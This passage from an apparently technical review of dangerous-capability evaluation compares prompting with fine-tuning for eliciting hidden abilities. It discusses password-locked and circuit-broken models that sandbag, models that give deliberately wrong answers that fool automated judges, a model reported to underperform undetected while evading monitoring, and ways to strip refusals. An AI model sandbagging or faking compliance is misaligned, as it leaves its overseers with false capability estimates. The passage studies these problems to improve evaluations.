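| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1 | 25.4 | 34.0 ± 10.6 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |

In-context demonstrations work better than fine-tuning on both password-locked models. They recover almost none of the hidden ability from the circuit-broken base model, while fine-tuning does well. No method recovers much from the instruction-tuned circuit-broken model.

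### Why the better method changes

When a researcher tells a model to sandbag and then adds correct demonstrations, the instruction calls for deliberately wrong answers while the demonstrations show right ones. Qwen mostly followed the demonstrations, and Mistral and Llama mostly followed the instruction. GPT-OSS scored far above chance without any demonstrations, so it probably ignored much of the instruction. These differences reflect how strongly each part of the prompt influences each model, which depends on the model's earlier training and has little to do with its knowledge of biology or computer security. Fine-tuning changes the weights directly, so its results depend less on which part of the prompt the model follows.

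A password-locked model has been trained, not instructed, to answer badly when a question comes in a familiar form without the password, so an unfamiliar prompt may be enough to disrupt this behavior. Prefill did as well as five demonstrations on both locked models, so the content of the demonstrations probably contributed little. If the red team behind Cedar had trained this model, it would presumably have included such prompts in the training data, and the result might have been very different.

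Fine-tuning did badly on the locked models at least partly because four examples were too few. The test was multiple choice, and Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples to unlock performance on MMLU, which is also multiple choice. A single demonstration worked on Cedar during the auditing game and on Oak after it, but those demonstrations were long transcripts, often with reasoning, and came from the test itself. The four examples here were single-letter answers from another test, so they gave the model far less to learn from.

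*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) gives further reason to expect results to depend on how the ability was hidden. It measures how a model's internal representations differ between honest and sandbagging answers. The direction of this difference in models told to sandbag was almost unrelated to its direction in models trained to sandbag. A method that cancels one form of sandbagging could easily leave the other in place.

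They also found that a password lock has a threshold. When they moved the internal state of a small Qwen model step by step from locked to unlocked, accuracy stayed low until about 60 per cent of the way and then rose steeply. A threshold would explain why two quite different prompts brought the locked Mistral models to nearly the same score, since a prompt either unlocks the model or does not. It could also make the shot curve misleading, as in the persona experiment with Llama, because the curve would stay flat while each demonstration moved the model closer to the threshold.

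Le and colleagues found that a circuit-broken model, by contrast, disrupts its representations afresh each time it processes text, so later layers undo a correction made at an earlier one. The model may be unable to use demonstrations without the password if they pass through the same disrupted layers, whereas fine-tuning can change the weights that cause the disruption. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because prefill raised the circuit-broken base model to 60.8 per cent without changing any weights. The demonstrations failed on that same model, so an evaluator who had tried only few-shot prompts would have wrongly concluded that only fine-tuning could reveal the ability.

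### How firm the comparison is

Niyigaba and colleagues tested few-shot prompting with only five demonstrations. For models told to sandbag, a prompt with hundreds of correct answers might override the instruction, as thousands of reversed labels eventually overrode what Gemini had learned in pretraining. But Mistral's scores fell with five demonstrations, so a hundred might not help. Demonstrations from WMDP itself might also have worked better than ones from MMLU, for either method.

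The number of training examples matters at least as much. Qwen's average WMDP score after full fine-tuning rose from 54.8 per cent with four examples to 59.5 with eight and 64.1 with sixteen, about level with the prompted score of 63.8. Prompting's nine-point lead on this model therefore came from the small training set. Mistral gained less than two points from the extra examples because four were already enough. Niyigaba and colleagues did not test larger training sets on the locked and circuit-broken models, where doing so would have been most useful.

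Results from training on four examples also varied widely. Qwen's standard deviation was 14.5 points on WMDP and 32.4 on the school science test, so some runs recovered nearly all of the hidden ability and others hardly any. With sixteen examples, both figures were below one point. Averages understate the danger because an attacker can repeat a small training run and keep the best result. The five WMDP runs had a mean of 54.8 and a standard deviation of 14.5, so at least one must have scored above 61 per cent, which puts prompting's lead over the best run at less than three points.

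Artificially hidden abilities may not resemble ones that a model might hide in practice. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform automatically, and training on a correct answer may simply have broken the habit. A model that reasons about its situation could perform well during training, leaving nothing to correct, and still underperform in tests where it doesn't expect to be trained. Under reinforcement learning, it could avoid ever producing the good answers that would earn a reward. However, a model that has to work out when to underperform, as Cedar and Oak did not, might reveal this in its written reasoning.

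The auditing game and its practice round also used only ten models, and all the sandbagging ones came from Llama-3.3-70B, so Taylor and colleagues don't estimate how often single-demonstration training would fail. The experiments don't include developers who try to block fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that someone hiding abilities from an auditor might also use techniques meant to make a model resist further training.

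Most low scores in real evaluations probably have more ordinary causes, such as a badly worded prompt or a task that was rare in the model's training. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about these cases than about deliberate sandbagging. They had trained their models to give good answers whenever the password appeared, so a few examples could elicit those answers. Without such training, fine-tuning may need many more demonstrations to elicit the same ability, and a run with one or four could miss much of it.

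## How refusals distort in-context scores on hazardous tasks

A model that can do a hazardous task may still score low on it, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Demonstrations in the prompt can change how often a model refuses as well as how well it answers. If scores rise as demonstrations are added, the model may only be refusing less often. Part of the gap between prompted and fine-tuned scores may also come from refusals rather than a difference in ability.

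### Separating the refusal rate from competence

If refusals score zero,

observed score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on the questions answered.

Suppose a model's competence on a hazardous test of 100 questions is 60 per cent, meaning that it would get 60 right if it tried them all, and that it refuses easy and hard questions equally often. Without demonstrations, it refuses 70 questions and gets 18 of the other 30 right. As the evaluator adds demonstrations, refusals fall to 10, and the model gets 54 of the other 90 right. The score has tripled, although the model's competence is still 60 per cent. A fine-tuned version never refuses and scores 70.

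| Per cent | No demonstrations | Many demonstrations | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Observed score | 18 | 54 | 70 |
| True competence | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Competence the evaluator can infer | 18 to 88 | 54 to 64 | 70 |

Fine-tuning beats the zero-shot score (the score without demonstrations) by 52 points. Refusals account for 42 of those points (the rise from 18 to 60), and greater competence accounts for the other 10. An evaluator who saw only the scores would credit the demonstrations with 36 of the 52 points, about 69 per cent of what fine-tuning achieved, even though they produced none of the gain in competence. The 69 per cent figure would therefore not predict how well demonstrations substitute for fine-tuning on a task the model never refuses.

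The last row of the table uses only figures that the evaluator can observe. At worst, the model would have got every refused question wrong, and at best it would have got every one right, so

observed score ≤ competence ≤ observed score + refusal rate.

Without demonstrations, this gives a range of 18 to 88 per cent, which is almost useless. With many demonstrations, the range shrinks to 54 to 64 per cent. Demonstrations can be worth including even when they teach the model nothing, because each refusal they remove narrows the range. The range is valid whichever questions the model refuses, as long as it makes an honest attempt at the others.

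### Which questions the model refuses

Discarding the refusals and reporting accuracy on the remaining questions gives the correct figure of 60 per cent in the example, with or without demonstrations, but only because the model refused easy and hard questions equally often.

Suppose instead that the test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and that the model would get 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones right. Its competence is still 60 per cent. Without demonstrations, it refuses all the hard questions and 20 of the easy ones. It gets 27 of the 30 it answers right, an accuracy of 90 per cent. With many demonstrations, it refuses only ten hard questions and gets 57 of the 90 it answers right, or 63 per cent. The model appears to get worse with more demonstrations because it has started to attempt the hard questions.

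The general formula is

accuracy on answered questions = competence − cov(refusal, correctness) / (1 − refusal rate).

Accuracy comes out too high if the model tends to refuse questions it would get wrong, which makes the covariance between refusal and correctness negative, and too low if it tends to refuse questions it would get right. The second case could happen if the pretraining data and the safety training both concentrated on the best-known hazards, so that the model refused most often where it knew most.

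If the model refuses the most dangerous questions and answers the mild ones, its accuracy measures performance only on the mild ones, even when hazard is unrelated to difficulty. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) makes this point about tests of social bias, where filtering out refusals makes the evaluation miss any group or topic on which the model often refuses. Its evidence comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the argument applies to any test that drops refusals before scoring.

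Refusals on WMDP do not seem to follow question difficulty. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) rewrote the benchmark's 3,668 multiple-choice questions as open questions and put each to Llama-3.1-8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times. Llama refused about 10 per cent of the attempts and Qwen about 1 per cent. When the researchers asked the original questions with the options, the refusals almost disappeared. Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it had never, sometimes or mostly refused in open form. In several subject areas, accuracy was at least as high on the mostly refused questions as on the never refused ones.

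On this benchmark, then, an evaluator could reasonably treat refusals as unrelated to difficulty. But both models are small, Qwen refused too rarely to give much evidence, and picking the right option is easier than writing a correct answer. Evaluators therefore need to check the assumption again for each model and task.

Current models refuse far more often on practical work in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research, and from 1 to 62 per cent on 46 tasks that concealed a real hazard in an attached file. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones, and the gap widened from biosafety level 1 to level 3. Combinations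 that refused more of the legitimate tasks also tended to refuse more of the hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues attribute to the surface wording of the requests.

Most of these refusals came from filters that the providers run alongside their models. A filter blocked 40 per cent of the legitimate tasks given to GPT-5.5, for example, while the model itself declined only 4 per cent. In a prompted test, a filter may read the demonstrations as well as the question. Each demonstration of a hazardous task adds more of the vocabulary that sets off a filter, so refusals could rise with the number of demonstrations and lower the score. Wintermute and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations, so this remains a conjecture. Someone who downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes them faces no such filter, so a score that an outside evaluator gets through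 a provider's service may be a poor predictor of what that person could achieve.

### Safety training and the shape of the shot curve

Refusals fall as demonstrations accumulate, at a rate that depends on what safety training changed in the model. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* by suppressing a behaviour through training and then showing the model examples of it in the prompt. They built on Xie and colleagues' account, in which a model infers from its prompt which familiar task it is facing.

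In the simplest version of their law, the model weighs two possibilities. Either the text follows the suppressed behaviour (1), or it follows some alternative (2), such as declining. After n demonstrations of the suppressed behaviour, the probability the model gives to another one is

p(n) = [ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)].

The priors, ρ₁ and ρ₂, are the weights the model gives the two possibilities before it sees any demonstrations. The per-example probabilities, P₁ and P₂, are how likely a given demonstration is under each possibility. K, the learning efficiency, is how much the model learns from each demonstration. In tests on artificial data, K was higher when demonstrations were longer.

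Suppose P₁ is 0.8, P₂ is 0.2 and K is 1. Each demonstration is four times as likely under the suppressed behaviour, so it multiplies the odds of that behaviour by four. If the prior ρ₁ is 1 per cent, the two possibilities become equally likely after about 3.3 demonstrations. If safety training cuts the prior to 0.01 per cent, this takes about 6.6. In both cases, p(n) eventually approaches 0.8. Training that changed only the prior would therefore delay the rise in the shot curve without changing its final height. If training instead reduced P₁ to 0.4, the curve could never rise above 0.4.

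Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers they had trained on text from five artificial sources, generated following Xie and colleagues. They then trained the models further to favour one source, and measured how well demonstrations could bring back the behaviour learned from the other four.

Supervised training on the favoured source shifted the prior abruptly towards that source once the amount of training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Small amounts of training changed the prior strongly but hardly affected the per-example probabilities, so the model retained information about the suppressed sources and demonstrations could restore them. Only heavier training reduced that information.

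Preference training had a broader effect. Arora and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. This changed the per-example probabilities of every source, lowering even those of the favoured source. A model's shot curve may therefore level off lower after preference training, and an evaluator could mistake this for a lack of ability.

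For a comparison closer to real evaluations, Arora and colleagues gave many-shot prompts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included reasoning questions, personality tests and a set of harmful requests. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior on the unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations their inferred probability still rose close to its maximum. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changed the model's default choice of task but did not remove its knowledge of the tasks.

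That conclusion depends on interpreting the Bayesian law's fitted values, and the law did not fit clearly better than simpler curves. Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion weights, its average error was 16.3 per cent, compared with 16.0 for an ordinary S-shaped curve and 16.8 for a power law. It did better at extrapolation on the artificial data. When the researchers fitted each law to the first 5 per cent of a shot curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law's error was 4.9 per cent and the next best was 6.2. They do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. They also measured the probability of a response, which does not show whether its content was correct, so the experiment tracks willingness far better than competence.

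A later study supports the idea that a prior and the evidence from demonstrations act separately. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers from personas it normally avoids, and also shifted its internal state towards or away from each persona. The two effects added up on the log-odds scale. Shifting the internal state moved the S-shaped shot curve left or right, as a change in the prior would. Their model of these effects made predictions for unseen settings that correlated at 0.98 with Llama's behaviour.

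In their version of the law, each new demonstration adds less evidence than the one before. If safety training has made the prior very low, refusals may not collapse even at the longest prompt an evaluator tries. The range for competence would then stay wide.

### Answers that are wrong on purpose

Refusals are at least visible. Some models instead answer harmful requests with responses that look dangerous but contain deliberate errors. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior in more than 80 models in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. Unlike the sandbagging in the auditing game, it misleads a user the model believes is malicious and may be close to what the developer would want, but it can have the same effect on a capability score.

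To measure how often models would choose to pretend to comply, the researchers gave them harmful requests and three explicit options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply. Rates of pretending varied widely, and across 41 models the researchers found no reliable relation to general capability. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never pretended, while larger and newer Gemini models pretended more often than smaller and older ones. Qwen3-32B pretended 19 per cent of the time with reasoning switched on and 5 per cent with it off. The three smaller Qwen3 models tested pretended no more than 4 per cent of the time in either mode. Because the researchers described pretending as an option and gave examples of it, these rates don't measure how often models pretend unprompted.

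A second experiment tested whether automated judges could spot the fakes. The researchers told each model to produce answers that looked harmful but would not work, removed any refusals, and passed the rest to eight judges that other researchers use to score harmful output. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that recognised the fakes should have given scores near zero. The scores for four of the models were:

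| Model writing the fakes | StrongReject judge | LlamaGuard judge | Average of eight judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

StrongReject is meant to distinguish a useful harmful answer from one that merely complies. It failed on the first three models even though it ran on GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model than most of the other judges used. LlamaGuard did best of the eight judges, but it is known to miss answers that really are harmful. More capable models generally wrote more convincing fakes, although GPT-5 was an exception.

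An evaluator can thus go wrong in either direction. A judge that goes by appearance counts the fakes as successes and makes the score too high. A judge with a reliable answer key counts them as errors, and since the model has not openly refused, the evaluator is likely to blame a lack of ability. The upper limit on competence must then allow for them:

competence ≤ observed score + refusal rate + share of deliberately wrong answers.

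In the many-demonstrations example, the model made 36 errors. If 15 of them could have been deliberate, the upper limit would rise from 64 to 79 per cent.

Finding that share requires a way to tell deliberate errors from honest ones. Panfilov and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of open models. In three models with 32 billion weights, the probes flagged more than 99 per cent of the fake answers and fewer than 5 per cent of answers to harmless questions. To check the probes against known answers, they used school mathematics problems that other researchers had rewritten around harmful topics. They kept only problems the model could solve in a harmless version, so a wrong answer to the harmful version was probably deliberate. The probes did well on the larger models but poorly on small ones, and they failed on a model whose written reasoning did not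 reflect its real behaviour. They also require access to the model's internal states, which outside evaluators usually lack.

Fake answers could also contaminate the demonstrations. An evaluator who asks a model to write worked examples of a hazardous task might collect convincing but wrong ones. Using them in the prompt or the training file would make the scores from either method less accurate.

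### Remedies and what they cost

Multiple-choice scoring is the easiest way to avoid refusals. The evaluator counts the option letter that the model gives the highest probability as its answer, instead of reading what the model writes, so every question gets an answer. In Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment, the model's most probable first word overall was also almost always a letter, even on questions that it mostly refused in open form. They found that the model refused less mainly because of the standard instruction to reply with a letter alone.

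However, the letter with the highest probability may differ from the answer the model would have written. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the two disagreed on 51 per cent of MMLU questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, which scored 41.0 per cent by its written answers and 34.9 per cent by the letter probabilities. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the difference on the same test was 20.6 points for a Gemma model but 0.4 for a Mistral one. All these models are old and small, and newer ones may be more consistent. But scoring the letter immediately also prevents a model from reasoning first, which could lower a current model's score much more. A high score also shows only that the model can recognise a correct fact, not that it can plan an experiment or correct a failed one.

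Another option is to replace the hazardous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. The rewritten mathematics problems come close to this ideal. Each harmful problem has a harmless version with the same arithmetic, so any difference in score between the two must come mostly from unwillingness. Few hazardous tasks have such a harmless version. In biology, the dangerous knowledge is often part of the skill itself, so removing the hazard changes what the test measures. Wintermute and colleagues found that harmless tasks can also draw many refusals if they mention pathogens or toxins. A proxy from a more distant field would avoid this, but it would be less closely related to the task that matters.

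A developer can instead test a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. This keeps the original task and lets the model write full answers with its reasoning. If Arora and colleagues are right that safety training mostly lowers a prior, such a model should need fewer demonstrations to reach the same plateau. Outside evaluators usually can't get one, though, and the training needed to make one may change the model's abilities. In the auditing game, training that removed refusals left most models with lower test scores. This training also offsets part of the saving from not fine-tuning, although one helpful-only model can be used for many tests.

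Researchers with access to a model's internal states can also suppress refusal by changing those states, without further training. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi did this with four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). Refusal rates on a mixed set of harmful and borderline requests fell from between 30 and 93 per cent to between 0.4 and 10 per cent. But scores on harmless tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning typically fell by a relative 5 to 30 per cent, and only two of the twelve comparisons showed no loss. In one version of the experiment, 40 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts never finished, compared with 2 per cent before the change. Earlier work found little damage in models that answer without reasoning, so the method may be more damaging to the reasoning models that evaluators now test.

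Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model refused to begin with. If suppression removes every refusal but costs a share L of the model's accuracy, then

score after suppression = (1 − L) × competence.

If refusals are unrelated to difficulty, the unaltered model scores (1 − refusal rate) × competence. Suppressing refusals therefore brings the score closer to true competence only if the refusal rate exceeds L, the fraction of competence lost to suppression. In the running example, a loss of 5 to 30 per cent would turn a competence of 60 into a score between 57 and 42, which is much closer to 60 than the 18 the model scored without demonstrations. With many demonstrations, however, the model scored 54 despite its refusals, so suppression would make the estimate worse if the loss exceeded 10 per cent.

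### Separating willingness from ability

None of these remedies shows how much of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning comes from refusals. A developer can find out by running both methods on a refusing model and a helpful-only one, with the same demonstrations for each. Suppose the refusing model has a competence of 60 per cent with many demonstrations and refuses 10 per cent of questions, as before. Fine-tuning, this time on harmless examples, raises its competence to 70 per cent, but the model still refuses 20 per cent of the hazardous questions.

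| Score, per cent | Many demonstrations | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing model | 54 | 56 |
| Helpful-only model | 60 | 70 |

Fine-tuning is only two points ahead of prompting with the refusing model, and a developer who tested only that model might conclude that prompting was an adequate substitute. The true difference in competence is the ten-point lead that fine-tuning has with the helpful-only model. Refusals nearly hide that lead here, whereas in the first example of this section they made it look far too large. The columns show that unwillingness lowers the score by 6 points with demonstrations and by 14 after fine-tuning.

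This reading assumes that the two models differ only in willingness. To check, the developer can give both the same demonstrations of a harmless task that neither refuses. If the helpful-only model scores lower there, the training that removed its refusals has probably also damaged its abilities, and its scores on the hazardous task will be too low. If only the refusing model gave deliberately wrong answers, refusals would appear to lower its score more than they do. The gap between the models would still reflect unwillingness, though, because deliberately wrong answers are also a sign of it.

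The full comparison requires fine-tuning, so it can't replace the fine-tuning test. It can show, on one model, whether the in-context test falls short because of refusals or because the prompt can't supply what training does. Arora and colleagues' comparison of the two Llama versions covers only the column for demonstrations. Even there, the base model is an imperfect stand-in for a helpful-only one, because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. A developer that can't do any fine-tuning would learn most from testing the helpful-only model with demonstrations, which keeps refusals out of the score. An outside evaluator without such a model can still publish the refusal rate beside the score, so that readers can work out the range.

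## Developers' fine-tuning tests in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI tested fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. Biology scores rose substantially, mainly because the model stopped refusing and had a web browser, while cybersecurity scores hardly changed. The study did not test prompts with many demonstrations, so one can only infer how much of the gain such prompts could have produced.

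### The training runs

Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker who could not have built gpt-oss but had the technical expertise, specialist data and computing budget (at least a million dollars) to train it further. They trained the model with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

To make the version that doesn't refuse, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and after some adjustment of the training settings the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. This is a helpful-only model, and its scores make it possible to split the total gain:

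total gain = (helpful-only score − released score) + (domain-trained score − helpful-only score).

The gap between the released and helpful-only models is the gain from removing refusals. The rest of the domain-trained model's gain comes from training on the domain and from any tools that only that model had. This split is approximate because the researchers mixed anti-refusal data into the biology model's training instead of building it on top of the helpful-only model.

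In biology, gpt-oss learned to alternate between reasoning and searching the web. Its training questions came from public and internal biology datasets and from the browsing tasks behind OpenAI's Deep Research product. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

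For cybersecurity, the model was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises like those in the auditing game. It had a terminal, security software and a browser that blocked sites with solutions.

### Gains in biology

The effect of refusals is clearest on Gryphon Free Response, which requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model refused and scored zero. After the biology training, it beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent.

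Of OpenAI's other three biology tests, two measure how well the model diagnoses errors in laboratory procedures, and one covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down. The released model seldom refused on these tests, so removing refusals could not have raised scores much, and any gain must have come mainly from browsing and the biology training. Even with the extra data on protocol errors, gpt-oss was worse than the experts at debugging protocols.

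Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to the anti-refusal training and the browser, which leaves a smaller part for the biology questions. Training was needed only to make the model better at searching with the browser. The released gpt-oss could already browse, so an evaluator could have given it the same access without changing its weights.

The researchers compared the biology-trained gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold for biological risk, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology-trained model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with browsing. It generally scored higher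 than the open models, though on most tests one of them scored at or near the released gpt-oss without browsing.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. But the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from the other open models. If fine-tuning would have improved those models as much, publishing gpt-oss added even less risk than it appears from the scores.

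Fine-tuning might also have taught the model biology it lacked. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether this had left a gap, the researchers removed refusals from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. The two models did about equally well in biology, so an attacker might gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But the researchers did not try this, and they list pretraining on the removed documents as one way an attacker might exceed their scores.

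### Why cybersecurity scores hardly moved

The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so training had no refusals to remove. Training slightly raised its score on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes several linked steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any test.

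The browser did not help either. The trained model did not try to use it in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing found something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on hacking challenges changed so little, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent.

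They also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs by a precursor to o3, using both the original runs and versions that gpt-oss had reworded. Neither version helped. This is the closest the study comes to testing demonstrations, and it gives little sign of a hidden ability that good examples could bring out. It doesn't show how well the same runs would have worked in a prompt, since prompting sometimes beats fine-tuning on the same examples.

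Repeated attempts offered another route to a higher score. If a challenge counts as solved when any of k attempts succeeds, the researchers model the percentage solved as

pass@k = 100 × [1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)],

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail together. With a p of 0.05 and fully independent attempts (α = 1), 27 attempts would solve 75 per cent of the challenges. With an α of 0.5, it would take about 730. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve reaches 75 per cent at 367 attempts. An attacker searching public code for flaws could afford that many, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

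The gain from training may have been small partly because of how the training was done. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data were limited and their software for running the agent was basic. More recent results suggest that specialised training can improve a stronger model. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes as built to find and exploit security flaws. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that it scored 48.5 per cent on the ExploitGym benchmark, compared with 42.4 per cent for OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the specialised model is better at most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

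ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the gap on another benchmark was 95 points because Astra refused every task. That gap is almost useless as a measure of competence. The 6-point gap on ExploitGym is more informative, but it would measure the effect of specialised training only if both models started from the same weights and neither refused.

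### What a prompt could have supplied

Wallace and colleagues did not test which parts of the gain a prompt could reproduce. The following is an inference from the experiments on harmless tasks, hidden abilities and refusals.

Demonstrations could probably have shown the model the format of a good answer. Graders mark Gryphon Free Response against a detailed scheme, and one or two sample answers would show how much detail earns credit. Enough demonstrations might also have made the model comply more often, as they did with Llama in Arora and colleagues' experiment. But OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to resist prompts designed to get around its refusals, so it might still have refused some requests even with a long prompt.

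A prompt can also show a style of reasoning, such as checking each step of a protocol against the failed result. This would probably have added little for gpt-oss, because it had already learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning and the researchers ran it at its highest reasoning setting.

Skill in long tool use is much harder to convey through demonstrations. A demonstration shows one successful run by another model, whereas in training the model makes its own mistakes and gets a reward when it recovers from them. The runs are also long. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of the 264 hacking challenges and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, the total is about 84 million tokens, or 84 times what fits in a million-token prompt.

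A prompt therefore cannot reproduce the search over many attempts that happens during training. An evaluator can still make many attempts at test time without demonstrations by running the unmodified model repeatedly, as the researchers did for their pass@k curve.

If this is right, an evaluator with the helpful-only gpt-oss, a browser and some demonstrations could have reproduced much of the biology gain without training the model on biology, though someone would still have had to train the helpful-only model. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning produced little gain to reproduce.

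### Elicitation in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a much stronger model, whose weights OpenAI has not published. To judge whether Astra could help novices create known biological threats, OpenAI tested a version that still refuses some requests. It reported each score twice, once as measured and once with refusals counted as right answers. The scores are percentages, and the thresholds come from human experts' performance.

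| Biology test | Measured score | Refusals counted as right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The adjustment matters most on tacit knowledge, where it adds the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions and raises Astra's score above the threshold. Three of the four scores were above their thresholds, and OpenAI treated Astra as having High capability in biology.

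The adjusted score is an upper limit on the current model's competence, provided that the model did not give wrong answers on purpose. That condition may not hold, since OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Fine-tuning could also raise competence above the limit by turning wrong answers into right ones. According to the card, OpenAI's elicitation included prompting and scaffolding (software that helps a model work as an agent). The card calls the results a lower bound on potential capabilities and lists fine-tuning among the methods that might bring out more.

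OpenAI also ran harder tests, meant to show whether Astra could help experts develop new threats. It reported helpful-only scores for these tests too, and they differed little from Astra's. When predicting how mutations change a human protein's function, Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only model 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals therefore explain little of the shortfall. Training on the domain might have reduced it, but OpenAI reports no such run for these tests.

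The protein test is close to an in-context test. OpenAI calls it a few-shot problem, in which the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations and predicts the rest. Varying the number of measurements would show how accuracy changes with the number of examples, and fine-tuning the model on the same measurements would give a score for comparison. OpenAI reports only the result with half the data.

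In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the highest level in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one way for a model to qualify is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A lower bound on Astra's capability was enough for this rating, since more fine-tuning could not have raised the rating even if it had made Astra more dangerous. In biology, Astra fell short of Critical, so better elicitation might in principle have changed its rating.

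Anthropic's 2026 system cards also report tests of less restricted model versions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a helpful-only variant planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign better than Claude Opus 5 did. In biology, the card concludes that Opus 5.5 could help make known weapons but not new ones, though its summary gives no elicitation method for that conclusion. The earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic ran its risk evaluations on Mythos, the less restricted configuration. Looser safeguards make filters less likely to block the test, but the model may still refuse some requests.

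Anthropic has also checked its test transcripts for signs of underperformance. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, some from a helpful-only version of the model. Another Claude model graded them for refusals, deliberate errors and low helpfulness. Such a check should catch open refusals but may miss convincing fakes, as most of the judges in Panfilov and colleagues' study did. It also can't detect an ability that only training would bring out.

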